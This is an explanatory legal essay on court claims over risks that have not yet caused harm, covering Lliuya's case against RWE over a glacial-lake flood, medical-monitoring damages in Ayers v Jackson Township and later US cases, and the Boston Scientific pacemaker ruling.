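In November 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued RWE, Germany's largest electricity producer, for a small share of the cost of protecting his house from a flood that had not happened. He lost in May 2025 because the chance of a flood reaching the house within thirty years was only about 1%. But the judges held that a large emitter can owe such a payment before any damage occurs.

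Lliuya co-owns a house in the city of Huaraz, about 25 km from Palcacocha, a glacial lake 4,560 metres up in the Andes. In 1941 the lake burst its natural dam, destroyed much of the city and killed several thousand people. The lake held 10 to 12 million cubic metres of water a few years before the flood. In February 2016 it held 17.4 million, despite new dams and drainage pipes. Lliuya feared that ice or rock would fall into the lake and push a wave over the dams.

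Lliuya argued that RWE's power stations had produced 0.47% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions between 1965 and 2010, so the company should pay 0.47% of the cost of lowering the lake, or about €17,000. He also wanted half of what he had spent on strengthening his house. In March 2025 he reduced the share he attributed to RWE to 0.38%.

The district court in Essen dismissed the claim in December 2016, reasoning that the danger would exist even without RWE's emissions. But the regional appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), ordered expert evidence in November 2017. The pandemic delayed the inspection. Judges, experts and lawyers travelled to Huaraz in May 2022, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG*.

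### From stopping a danger to paying for protection

Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, a property owner can demand that whoever is responsible for an interference with the property remove it, and can sue for an injunction if further interference is likely. The text mentions only *further* interference, but German courts also apply it when there is a serious threat of a first interference.

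Lliuya could not usefully ask for an injunction against emissions, because the carbon dioxide was already in the air. The Hamm judges reached a claim for money in four steps:

1. A person who threatens someone's property must do whatever is needed to prevent the harm, which can mean taking action as well as stopping.
2. If the owner does this work himself, he can recover the cost, because he has done the other person's job or saved that person the expense.
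3. If the other person firmly refuses to act, a court can declare in advance that he must bear the cost.
4. If many people contribute to the danger, each pays only in proportion to his contribution.

The payment depends on the cost of prevention, as it did when an English court awarded Hooper damages in place of an injunction. Unlike Hooper, Lliuya could not get the money up front, because German law does not give owners an advance for such work. Even if he had fully won this part of his claim, the court would only have declared that RWE must pay its share of any protection costs he later had to bear.

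The third step was also legally doubtful. In March 2023 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had refused a similar declaration in a dispute between neighbours. It said the owner should either do the work and then sue for the cost, or get an order for removal and enforce it. The Hamm judges acknowledged that this ruling might count against Lliuya, but they made an exception because he could not afford flood defences and no single emitter could be made to remove the whole danger.

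### Why thirty years

Unlike the English judges, the Hamm judges set a limit on how far ahead they would look, which was thirty years in this case. For the claim to succeed under section 1004, damage had to be concretely foreseeable, reasonably soon and sufficiently probable.

Lliuya's side cited German flood law, which bases flood zones on the flood expected once in a hundred years. The judges replied that those rules guide public authorities in protecting everybody, whereas a private company should pay only for a more concrete threat to a particular owner. They also doubted that serious forecasts were possible beyond thirty years, because the lake had changed drastically in 1941 and 2003, an earthquake had damaged its defences in 1970, and nobody could have predicted any of this a few decades earlier. But they would not choose a period shorter than thirty years, since a flood could destroy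 the house and might kill people.

This would help the villagers below the dam, because a 2% annual chance of failure comes to about 45% over thirty years, and they would not have to say when the dam would fail. RWE's lawyer argued at the hearing that the probability had to be at least 50%, according to the German news report *Anden-Bauer gegen RWE* (2025), a threshold the villagers would narrowly miss. The judges did not adopt his figure or set any other minimum, and applied a sliding scale much like Justice Ryan's.

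### How the experts reached one per cent

The court appointed two engineering professors, Katzenbach of Darmstadt and Hübl of Vienna. They began with the unstable blocks of ice that Peruvian agencies had identified above the lake. Using a terrain model based partly on a drone survey, they simulated the falling ice, the wave it would cause, the water spilling over the dams, and the flood's path down the valley.

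They calculated that water would reach Lliuya's land only if at least 1.4 million cubic metres of ice fell into the lake along its length. The largest single block was about 1.2 million cubic metres, but three neighbouring blocks together came to 2.5 million.

To estimate how often large waves occur, they fitted a statistical curve for extreme events to four slides and avalanches recorded over twenty years, and later added a fifth. In their first report they took "sufficient probability" to mean more than 50%, and therefore studied an event expected once in 45 years, which has roughly an even chance of happening within thirty:

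$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{45}\right)^{30} \approx 49\%$$

An event of that size would involve at most 600,000 cubic metres of ice and would not flood the property. In April 2024 the judges asked the experts how likely a flood was to reach the property at all. The experts put the probability at well below 3%, and at the hearing in March 2025 they put it at 1%.

In the smallest flood that would reach the property, the water was expected to be 0.5 to 1 metre deep at the back, moving at less than a metre per second, and about 10 cm deep at the front. Some later simulations, which allowed for heavy erosion, gave depths of less than 10 cm. One gave 1 to 2 metres, but the experts considered its assumptions unrealistic. Linklaters' *Peruvian farmer's defeat against RWE*, a law firm's account, reports the experts' view that a flood would not materially damage the structure of the house.

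### The dispute over the method

Lliuya's side objected that the experts had left out rockfalls. The experts replied that the lake lies in very stable rock, that there had been no rockfall there for 83 years, and that their simulations of large icefalls covered rockfalls of up to about 2 million cubic metres. Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025), a commentary by two legal scholars, notes that a rockfall buried a Swiss mountain village on the day of the judgment. The Swiss rockfall shows how destructive such events can be, but it is little evidence of how likely one is above Palcacocha.

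The more serious objection was that the court's experts had relied on past data to estimate the risk in a warmer future. As permafrost (permanently frozen ground) thaws, mountainsides become less stable, so a record of the past twenty years may understate the danger in the next thirty. Lliuya's expert wanted to multiply the estimate by a "climate factor", which he said could raise the probability to 10 or even 20%. The court's experts replied that their calculations already took climate change into account. Verfassungsblog says they also rejected the factor because there was too little local data on permafrost, and suggests that the court should have had that data collected.

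That is a fair criticism, because a 1% chance over thirty years is about the same as one flood every 3,000 years, and five events in two decades are weak evidence about something so rare. But Lliuya's own evidence was not much firmer. One of his experts, the Swiss glaciologist Wilfried Haeberli, said that large falls into the lake happen between once a century and once a millennium. Over thirty years, that is a probability of between 3% and 26%, and not every such fall would flood the house.

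The formula that Ord and colleagues used for the collider gives a rough idea of how much the doubts matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the experts' method was badly wrong, and that the true risk is then 20%. The overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

The judges said they would have dismissed the claim even if the experts' estimate of the flood risk had been two or four times as high. They did not say what they would have done if the estimate had been 20%.

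Lliuya also lost part of his case by raising it too late. In January 2024 his lawyers argued that two other glacial lakes added to the danger, but the judges refused to consider them because a local mountain guide could have mentioned them years earlier. Considering them would have required another expedition to Peru. The villagers of Wilsonville, by contrast, relied on every route by which the waste might escape.

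### Liable in principle

The judges could have dismissed the claim on the 1% figure alone, but they spent about 60 of their 139 pages on whether RWE could be liable if the danger were real, and rejected nearly all of RWE's defences.

RWE's main defence was that its emissions were too small to matter. The judges held it sufficient that, on Lliuya's account, the danger would have been smaller without RWE's emissions, even if those emissions could not have caused it alone. They judged the size of RWE's share by comparing it with other emitters' shares. In the study that Lliuya relied on, RWE ranked 23rd of the 81 largest emitters, and even the largest had caused less than 3.6% of total emissions. On this approach, an ordinary driver's share is far too small for liability, which answers the worry that everyone could sue everyone.

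RWE also argued that it could not have foreseen the harm. The judges thought that a large energy company could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal would warm the climate and melt glaciers. They cited a 1965 report by the American president's science advisers. RWE's power station permits were no defence either, because conduct that public law allows can still violate a private owner's rights.

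RWE argued that the danger was too remote, but also that Lliuya had sued too late, because the lake had already been dangerously full in 2009 and the three-year limitation period ran from the end of that year. A claimant who waits for better evidence of a slowly growing danger may therefore lose the right to sue. The judges considered that Lliuya had sued in time, because the authorities lowered the lake after 2009 and a new period started when it filled up again.

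The judges cited a 1955 decision of the Federal Court of Justice to show that a small contribution can still be a legal cause. In that case, a person died after a vaccination, and the court treated the vaccination as the legal cause even though the chance of such a death was less than 0.01%, or under a hundredth of the flood risk in Lliuya's case. A claim brought before any harm occurs is harder to win because the court has to decide whether a harm that will probably never happen justifies making someone pay.

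### How far the ruling binds anyone

Both sides claimed success. RWE (2025) announced that the attempt to create a precedent had failed, while Germanwatch, the campaign group that supported Lliuya, said in its statement *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) that the court had made legal history.

RWE is right that no court has to follow the passage on liability. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) explains that the passage was obiter dictum, meaning the result did not depend on it. German courts are also mostly free to depart from one another's rulings. A Verfassungsblog article predicts that lower courts will follow Hamm anyway, to avoid needless appeals, and calls the judgment a significant breakthrough. One of its two writers, Jan-Erik Schirmer, is not a detached observer, because he also wrote a book on climate liability that the judges cite repeatedly.

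The ruling is also limited because the judges assumed most of Lliuya's facts to be true, so that they could decide whether his claim made legal sense before testing the evidence. They then tested only the flood risk. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they never had to determine how much RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting of the glacier. The next claimant will have to prove that contribution, which RWE disputes.

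The Federal Court of Justice has not ruled on the question either. The Hamm judges refused permission to appeal, and Linklaters notes that the sum in dispute was too small for Lliuya to challenge the refusal. The small sum had, however, made his claim easier to describe as fair. *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a paper by the German parliament's research service, predicts that the Federal Court will make the final decision if a claim of this kind ever succeeds.

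### Urgenda and the meaning of "immediate"

The Dutch Supreme Court considered risks over a longer period in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019). It upheld an order, obtained by the environmental foundation Urgenda, that the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must take suitable measures against a "real and immediate" risk to people's lives. The judges held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm may be decades away.

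Like RWE, the Dutch state argued unsuccessfully that its share of world emissions was too small to matter. But Urgenda sued a government, which has a duty to protect its whole population. The Hamm judges gave much the same reason for not applying public flood standards to a private company. Urgenda also relied on a danger very likely to harm many people somewhere in the country, whereas Lliuya had to show that water would reach one particular house.

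The Dutch reading of "immediate" would not have saved his claim. If the risk stayed the same, the chance of a flood reaching the house within a hundred years would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100/30} \approx 3.3\%$$

That is still less than 4%, a risk that the Hamm judges were prepared to assume but would have rejected as too low. Assessing the risk over a longer period helps a claimant much more when the harm is almost certain to happen eventually, as with rising seas.

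### After the judgment

A different claimant might do better under the same law. Verfassungsblog suggests that a neighbour living closer to the river could have shown a much higher risk, and the Bundestag's researchers report that Lliuya's lawyer hoped to represent such a neighbour. Greenpeace's November 2025 briefing *Am Oberlandesgericht Hamm* considers what the ruling means for Ulf Allhoff-Cramer, a German farmer suing Volkswagen in the same court. It acknowledges that a claimant must still prove a concrete danger and its cause.

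In June 2026 a Paris court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies on a different legal basis. Quell and Corbet (2026), in *Paris court gives French oil company TotalEnergies 6 months*, report that the judges applied a 2017 French statute requiring companies to prevent environmental risks and human rights abuses. The judges gave TotalEnergies six months to report the environmental risks caused by the use of its oil and gas. Because the statute imposed this duty, the environmental groups and the city of Paris did not need to show a threat to anyone's house. They also wanted the company to cut oil production by 37% and gas production by 25% by 2030, but the court did not order this. It scheduled a hearing for January 2027 to consider the company's new assessment.

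## Ayers v Jackson Township: damages for a raised risk of disease

An injunction or a payment towards flood defences helps people only while they can still avoid the danger. It was too late for that in Jackson Township, New Jersey, where 339 residents sued over contaminated well water that some of them had been drinking for up to six years. None claimed to be ill from it yet, but they sought damages for their raised risk of disease and the cost of medical monitoring, meaning regular tests to catch a disease early. In 1987 New Jersey's highest court refused damages for the risk but allowed the cost of the tests. American courts have disagreed about that compromise ever since.

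### What the jury awarded

The township opened a landfill in 1972. Its state permit excluded liquid industrial waste and limited how deep waste could go. The township failed to monitor the liquids dumped there and ignored the depth limit. Twelve chemicals, four of them known to cause cancer, seeped into the residents' wells. In November 1978 the local health board told people to stop drinking the well water, and for nearly two years they depended on delivered water, mostly in barrels that weighed over 100 pounds.

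The jury awarded the residents about \$15.9 million. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, the New Jersey Supreme Court listed the main items in the award and decided which ones the residents could keep.

| Claim | Jury's award | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty months without running water | \$5,396,940 | Allowed |
| Distress at having drunk the water | \$2,056,480 | Refused |
| Future medical tests | \$8,204,500 | Allowed |
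| Raised risk of disease | None: the trial judge had dismissed this claim | Refused |

The award for distress failed because a state statute bars damages for "pain and suffering" against public bodies in most cases. A private polluter might have had to pay it. The award for tests came to about \$24,200 per resident.

The residents' toxicologist, Joseph Highland, testified that they had a higher risk of cancer, but he could not say how much higher because nobody knew how the chemicals acted in combination. The judges accepted that the raised risk was an "injury" under the statute. Unlike the English asbestos workers in *Rothwell*, the residents lost because a jury would have had no figure for the extra risk. The judges also feared vast numbers of claims over illnesses that might never occur, and the legislature had asked courts to be cautious about new kinds of claim against public bodies.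 The judges did not decide whether a claimant could recover damages by showing that disease was reasonably probable.

A dissenting judge pointed out that courts award other damages that are hard to measure, such as those for assault, trespass and lost reputation. The majority answered that those wrongs have already happened by the time of the trial, whereas the residents might never fall ill.

The majority admitted that their ruling might leave some victims without compensation. Cancer can appear decades after exposure and has many causes, so a resident who developed it might be unable to prove that the water caused it. But the majority confirmed that a resident who fell ill later could bring a second lawsuit. The time limit would start only when she discovered the illness and its possible cause, and the rule against splitting one dispute into several cases would not bar her claim.

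### Why the residents could recover the cost of tests

A lower appeal court had overturned the award for medical tests, reasoning that because nobody could quantify the risk, it was impossible to say whether it justified a lifetime of check-ups. The state's highest court disagreed because a doctor can sensibly recommend tests for a disease that the patient probably won't get.

The New Jersey court borrowed an example from a federal case. In the example, a motorbike runs a red light and knocks a man down. He lands on his head, and the hospital recommends a series of expensive tests, which find nothing wrong. Most people would think the rider should pay for the tests. The federal case itself concerned 149 orphans who had survived a plane crash during the evacuation of Vietnam in 1975. The judge ordered the manufacturer, Lockheed, to set up a \$450,000 fund to start paying for their examinations.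 The New Jersey court also cited the Reserve Mining order, which rested on a reasonable medical concern.

A claimant in New Jersey therefore has to show, through expert evidence, that the tests are reasonable and necessary. The court considers how much of the chemical she was exposed to, how toxic it is, how serious the disease would be, how far her risk has risen, and how much an early diagnosis would help. The American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes the Restatement of Torts, has since drafted a more formal rule. According to the Federalist Society's *ALI to Vote on No-Injury Medical Monitoring Proposal*, the 2023 version had five conditions:

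1. the defendant exposed the claimant to a significantly increased risk of serious bodily harm;
2. the defendant acted wrongfully, and this caused the need for monitoring;
3. tests exist that can detect the harm sooner, and detecting it sooner would help;
4. the tests differ from those that doctors recommend to people without the exposure;
5. accepted medical practice treats the tests as reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce the harm.

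The third condition confines the remedy to harms that develop slowly and respond to treatment.

The New Jersey court also changed how public bodies should normally pay for medical tests in future cases. Residents can spend a lump sum on other things, so the court preferred a supervised fund that pays for tests as people have them. It let the Jackson residents keep their lump sums because neither side had asked for a fund at trial.

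### The American split

In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), toxic waste from a Firestone tyre factory had contaminated the wells of four people who lived near a landfill. California's Supreme Court allowed the cost of monitoring even if cancer was unlikely, using much the same factors as the New Jersey court. It was stricter about fear of cancer, allowing a claimant to recover for it only if she would probably get the disease, unless the defendant's conduct was especially bad.

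The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter, had worked among asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years, and his experts put his added risk of a fatal disease at between 1% and 5%. He sued under a federal statute for injured railway workers. The Court refused to let him recover a lump sum for medical monitoring while he had no symptoms. It reasoned that tens of millions of Americans might have had some exposure to a dangerous substance, and that it is hard to separate the tests an exposure makes necessary from those everyone should have anyway. These objections are stronger against lump sums than against monitoring itself, and the Court noted that other courts had used limits such as supervised funds.

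*Buckley* does not bind state courts interpreting their own law, but it has influenced them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), which opposes these claims, counts about two state high courts rejecting them for every one accepting them since 1997. New Hampshire joined the majority in *Brown v. Saint-Gobain*, after a plastics plant in Merrimack released toxic chemicals into the air and groundwater. NHPR's *NH Supreme Court rules against medical monitoring for people exposed to toxins* (2023) reports that a federal judge had asked the state's highest court whether a polluter could be made to pay for testing. The court answered that a raised risk of disease is not a legal injury. The Delaware Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Baker v. Croda Inc* (2023).

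The Institute nevertheless went ahead with its rule. Opponents cited a survey finding that courts in 28 states had rejected monitoring without injury, while the Institute's drafters listed 16 states and the District of Columbia that allowed it or seemed to. Many states have no clear ruling, so each side could say the count favoured it. The American Law Institute's *Special Instructions* record that members voted down a physical-injury requirement in 2023 but ran out of time to approve the section. Its *Actions Taken at the Annual Meeting* (2024) reports that they approved it in May 2024, after defeating a motion to replace the rule. The whole volume received final approval in May 2025. Judges often cite the Restatement but don't have to follow it.

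In *Smith v. Terumo BCT, Inc* (2025), however, the Colorado Court of Appeals rejected a claim by people living near two plants for the cost of tests for early signs of cancer. The plants sterilised medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas known to cause cancer, and had a state permit for their emissions. Edward Smith, who brought the case, argued that the gas had changed the structure of his body and that he now needed tests he would have to pay for. The court held that neither the change nor the need for tests was an injury, so he lacked standing. On 31 August 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear his appeal, though Justice Hood would have considered whether the cost of necessary tests is itself an injury. Federal courts have their own standing rule, which also makes it hard to claim damages for a future harm.

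Two weeks earlier, the Georgia Supreme Court had left the question open in *Bio-Lab, Inc. v. Tartt* (2026). In September 2024 a fire at a Bio-Lab chemical plant sent up a toxic plume, and officials ordered more than 17,000 people to evacuate. Residents asked a federal court for an injunction requiring the company to fund a monitoring programme. The Georgia Supreme Court said the residents must first show a legal injury, which need not be physical, and then show that ordinary remedies are inadequate. If the injury is only threatened, it must also be imminent.

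This gives people who own or rent land an advantage. If smoke drifts onto a resident's property, she could argue that it has already injured her by invading her property rights. A visitor who breathed the same smoke has no land to rely on. If the visitor's only complaint is a cancer that might appear in twenty years, a judge may well call it too remote. *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (Alston & Bird, 2026) advises defendants to contest both the alleged injury and whether the claim meets the requirements for an injunction.

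### Britain and Canada

Under *Rothwell*, most people in Britain still can't sue over a risk alone. In 2009 the Scottish Parliament reversed the case's result with a statute that makes pleural plaques an injury for which a worker can claim damages, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the statute in 2011. Northern Ireland passed a similar law. But a worker who has breathed asbestos dust and has no plaques still can't claim, even if his risk of cancer is the same as that of a worker who has them.

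The Supreme Court of Canada considered another way around the injury requirement in *Atlantic Lottery v. Babstock* (2020). The claimants said that video gambling machines were inherently dangerous and addictive, and that the public corporation running them had failed to warn players. They asked for the corporation's profits without trying to prove that anyone had suffered harm. Such a claim avoids the problem that defeated the Jackson residents, because calculating the profits doesn't require quantifying the risk. If it succeeded, it would also remove the financial reason for taking the risk.

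The court struck out the claim. It held that a person has no right to be free from the mere prospect of damage. Without damage, the players had no claim in negligence, so the court could not award them the profits.

### A catheter in the heart

Diane Dillon was at risk too, but she also had an injury. In 1989 a surgeon in Illinois inserted a 16-centimetre catheter into a vein in her chest for chemotherapy. When he removed it the next year, he left nine centimetres behind, and the fragment travelled to her heart. Most of her doctors thought taking it out would be more dangerous than leaving it in. Their estimates of her risk of infection ranged from almost zero to 20%, and she had a smaller risk of an irregular heartbeat or a perforated heart. The jury awarded her \$3 million for past and future pain and suffering, and \$500,000 for the increased risk of future injuries.

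Most American courts would have refused the \$500,000. Under the traditional rule, a claimant with a 51% chance of a future illness recovers as if it were certain, while one with a 49% chance recovers nothing for it. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), the judges abandoned that rule, which they had followed since 1909. They held that a claimant can recover for an unlikely future injury, but that the award must reflect how unlikely it is. They endorsed the substance of a jury instruction from Connecticut, under which

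$$\text{award} = \text{probability of the harm} \times \text{damages if it were certain}$$

If a heart infection would justify \$1 million and the jury accepts a 20% risk, it should award \$200,000. Nobody had told Dillon's jury to scale the award this way, so the judges ordered a new trial on that one item of damages.

Fordham used the same formula to criticise payments for risk in the asbestos cases, but the Illinois court had a strong reason to accept its inaccuracy, because a claimant there can sue only once for a single wrong. If Dillon had received nothing for the risk of infection and then developed one, she could not have returned to court. The New Jersey court had allowed the Jackson residents to sue again if they became ill, so it had less need to compensate them for the risk in the first lawsuit. English courts can award provisional damages, which let a claimant take a smaller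 sum now and return for more if a specified disease develops. But the claimant must already have a valid claim, so provisional damages would not have helped the workers in *Rothwell*.

Dillon also had a valid claim apart from the risk of infection. The surgeon's negligence had left a piece of plastic lodged in her heart, and the future risk only increased the damages. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020), the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed in *Berry v. City of Chicago* that risk alone does not support a claim for damages. Residents said the city's work on water mains and meters had put them at risk, and they asked for the cost of monitoring. The court refused because the residents had no present physical injury.

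The distinction limits the number of claims, because far fewer people have catheters in their hearts than have drunk contaminated water, but it does not depend on the size of the risk. In Illinois, someone with a trivial injury and a 1% risk of cancer can recover for the risk, while a neighbour with a 40% risk but no injury recovers nothing.

### \$30,000 now or \$1 million later

Suppose a company's chemical leak gives each of 100 people a 3% risk of an illness that would do \$1 million of harm. On average, three will fall ill. A court could make the company pay each of the 100 people \$30,000 now, or wait and make it pay \$1 million to each person who falls ill. The company can expect to pay \$3 million either way, ignoring interest.

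Waiting is fairer to the people who fall ill. Fordham's objection applies to paying now, which would leave each of the three \$970,000 short. All 100 could avoid this shortfall by spending their award on insurance that pays \$1 million on diagnosis. But an insurer would charge more than \$30,000 to cover its own costs, if it was willing to insure people with a known exposure.

The comparison changes if the illness has other causes. Suppose ten of the 100 people would have developed it anyway. There will then be about thirteen cases, and doctors usually can't tell which three came from the leak. The chance that the leak caused any particular case is

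$$\frac{3}{13} \approx 23\%$$

A civil claimant must show that this is above 50%, so all thirteen lose and the company pays nothing. If only two people would have fallen ill anyway, the figure is 3 in 5, or 60%. All five then win, and the company pays \$5 million for \$3 million of harm. Waiting therefore gives companies the right incentive only when doctors can trace each illness to its cause. A payment now would be \$3 million in both situations, but only if experts can establish the 3% figure. Highland could not establish such a figure for the Jackson residents.

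The best argument for making the company pay now is that it may be bankrupt by the time anyone falls ill. With a disease as slow as asbestos cancer, a company has plenty of time to fail or to pay out its money to shareholders. If there is a 40% chance that it will have nothing left for the victims, its expected payment falls from \$3 million to \$1.8 million.

But insolvency can also be a reason not to pay healthy people first. If the leak has already made some people ill and the company has only \$3 million, paying \$30,000 to each of the 100 leaves nothing for the sick. One of the motions that the Institute's members defeated in 2023 would have ruled out monitoring payments that posed a significant risk to compensation for people already injured.

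A fund could avoid most of these problems. The company would pay \$3 million into it now, and the fund would pay \$1 million to each person who fell ill. Healthy people would get nothing, and the money would still be there if the company later went bankrupt. If each person's risk is independent, there is about a 35% chance that more than three will fall ill and the fund will run short, although interest would help. If the illness has other causes, the fund would also need a rule for sharing the money when nobody can tell which cases the company caused. New Jersey's judges recommended a fund only for tests, and asked the legislature to consider the larger problem of compensation.

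Tests can also reduce the total the company pays. If they cost \$5,000 per person and early treatment halves the harm from each illness, the company pays \$500,000 for tests and \$1.5 million for the three illnesses. That is \$1 million less than it would have paid without the tests.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the law professor and philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued that exposing someone to a risk harms her even if the risk never materialises. People have an interest in keeping their chances of injury low, and someone whose chance of cancer has risen by three percentage points is worse off in that respect from the day of the exposure. People evidently value a lower risk, since they pay more for safer cars and demand higher wages for dangerous work.

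Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, disagreed. He pointed out that a person's probability of harm depends on the group in which we place her. Suppose three of the 100 people near the leak have a gene that makes the chemical deadly to them, and it is harmless to everyone else. The 3% figure is then correct for the group but not for any individual, because three people were certain to fall ill and the other 97 were never in danger. On this view, the 97 have lost nothing, and the risk only reflects the fact that no one knew who had the gene.

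That is persuasive when the outcome is already settled but unknown, and less so when the illness depends on future events, such as a chance mutation years later. Even where the outcome is settled, Finkelstein answers that people have to make decisions with the information they have. A woman who might have the gene will sensibly worry, save money and see a doctor, whether or not she turns out to have it.

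In *Unrealized Torts* (2002), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky objected on legal grounds that negligence law imposes a duty not to injure people, rather than a duty to avoid conduct that might injure them. Someone put at risk may be about to suffer a wrong, but has not suffered one yet. If risk counted as an injury, a driver who ran a red light and hit nobody would owe something to everyone at the crossing. If a life is worth \$5 million, a pedestrian with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed would be entitled to \$50, far less than the lawsuit would cost.

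The pedestrian's claim is small enough to ignore for practical reasons. By the same arithmetic, someone with a 3% chance of a million-dollar illness has a \$30,000 claim, which is too large to ignore on those grounds. A harder objection for Finkelstein to answer is that people who do fall ill would seem to suffer two harms, the risk and then the disease, so a court would have to deduct the first payment from the second.

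A claim for monitoring avoids much of this dispute, because the claimant asks for the price of tests, not the value of the risk. The man knocked down by the motorbike has lost the price of his tests even if Perry is right that he was never in danger. Opponents reply that if a risk doesn't count as an injury, a cost resulting from it shouldn't either, or else anyone could create an injury by booking a scan. The Institute's conditions answer this objection fairly well, since accepted medical practice has to support the tests and the claimant's anxiety is not enough.

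## The Boston Scientific pacemakers: products treated as defective before they fail

In July 2005 the American company Guidant wrote to doctors about two of its pacemaker models. A seal could decay, draining the battery early, and the pacemaker might then stop stimulating the heart without warning. That autumn German surgeons replaced the pacemakers of two patients. Their health insurer, AOK, claimed money from the importer, which later became part of Boston Scientific. Nobody had tested the old pacemakers before they were thrown away, so AOK could not show that either was faulty. It still won in 2015 because European judges allowed courts to treat every device in a suspect group as defective.

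### Failure rates below one per cent

The figures appear in *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), the final judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). Guidant had sold 78,000 of the pacemakers, and about 28,000 were still in patients' bodies. It forecast that between 0.17% and 0.51% of those, or about 48 to 143 devices, would fail during their remaining life. In January 2006 it raised the forecast to between 0.31% and 0.88%. An expert put the probability of failure at 17 to 20 times the usual level for a pacemaker.

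Even the highest of these forecasts is below the 1% flood risk that the court found too low in Lliuya's claim against RWE. But Lliuya had to show that harm was sufficiently probable, whereas AOK had to show that the pacemakers were less safe than patients could reasonably expect.

A second insurer's claim concerned an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. A magnetic switch in this model could stick and prevent the shock. Guidant had confirmed four such faults in 46,000 devices, or about 1 in 11,500, and suspected a fifth. The Bundesgerichtshof, which ruled on both claims on the same day, noted that the hospital had reported a faulty switch in this patient's device. The lower court had thought it unnecessary to decide whether the report was right.

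### How an operation became damage

Under the European directive of 1985, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every care. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people may reasonably expect. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, the manufacturer argued that the relevant expectations were those of medical specialists, who know that no implant is perfectly safe. The German judges preferred the patient's view, reasoning that someone whose life may depend on a device can expect a failure rate close to zero.

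The German court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (2015) that patients may expect an especially high level of safety from such devices because of what the devices do and how vulnerable the patients are. If a group or production series has a potential defect, a court may therefore classify every device in it as defective without proof about any particular one. According to the law firm Michelmores, the Advocate General, who advises the court, had argued that waiting for actual damage would defeat the law's preventive purpose. On this reasoning, a pacemaker that works perfectly can still be defective because nobody can safely rely on it.

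To recover compensation under the directive, AOK also had to show damage. The EU judges held that an operation to replace a defective implant counts as damage from personal injury if it is necessary to remove the defect. Compensation covers what is needed to restore the safety the patient could expect. The judges thought the pacemaker replacements met this test because Guidant had advised doctors to consider replacing the devices. For the defibrillators, Guidant had advised only switching off the magnet function, and the judges left the German court to decide whether that would have made the devices safe.

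AOK kept its awards of €2,655.38 for one patient and €5,914.07 for the other. Guidant had supplied the new pacemakers free, and both patients would eventually have needed replacements, so AOK claimed only the wasted part of the cost of the first operations. One pacemaker, for example, should have lasted 91 months, but surgeons removed it after about 72, with a fifth of its life unused. The other insurer had won €5,952.80 for the defibrillator, but the Bundesgerichtshof set that award aside and sent the case back because nobody had established whether the patient needed the operation.

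AOK recovered only the cost of a precaution, so a patient who had kept her pacemaker and worried about it would have received nothing. The operation also had to be necessary, which stops people from creating a claim by having pointless surgery. The American rules on medical monitoring similarly require a medical reason for the tests. But the EU judges applied the necessity requirement loosely. Guidant's advice to consider replacement was for patients who depended on their pacemakers, and the judges did not discuss whether AOK's two patients did. Surgery carries risks such as infection, so for someone who could manage without a pacemaker for a while, a 0.5% failure rate might be less dangerous than the operation.

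### Beyond implants

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling extends. Global Compliance News suggested it could cover safety equipment, children's products and fire prevention equipment. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, read it more narrowly, as a rule for products with special functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) thought the decision was limited to life-sustaining devices but wondered whether national courts would extend it to other medical devices or other products with an increased risk of failure.

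The versions of the judgment in different languages don't settle the question. The Polish version describes the danger of these devices as an excessively high *probability* of injury, while the German version, which is in the language of the case, describes it as an exceptional *potential* for harm. The German wording fits the facts better, since Guidant expected fewer than one pacemaker in a hundred to fail. It also resembles Justice Ryan's sliding scale in the Wilsonville case. But the EU judges gave no minimum failure rate, and every product line has some failures. Bergkamp (2017) criticised their test in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, an article about what level of risk is acceptable.

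The requirement of damage probably limits the ruling more than the definition of a defect does. If one smoke alarm in 200 from a certain factory would not sound in a fire, a court might well call the whole series defective, because people depend on alarms for their lives. But a family that throws its alarm away and buys another has only lost the price of an alarm, and the directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself. Replacing a pacemaker requires surgery, so the patient suffers more than the loss of the product's price.

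A higher safety standard for implants does not guarantee that patients win. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung* (2023), a patient lost her case over an artificial hip even though its ceramic lining had broken. Voigt's *(Medizin-)Produkthaftung zwischen traditionellem und extensivem Produktfehlerbegriff* (2024) places that decision in the same line of German case law as the pacemaker cases.

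### The 2024 Directive and software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied to products marketed "after 9 December", but the old rules stopped applying to products marketed from 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed this gap.

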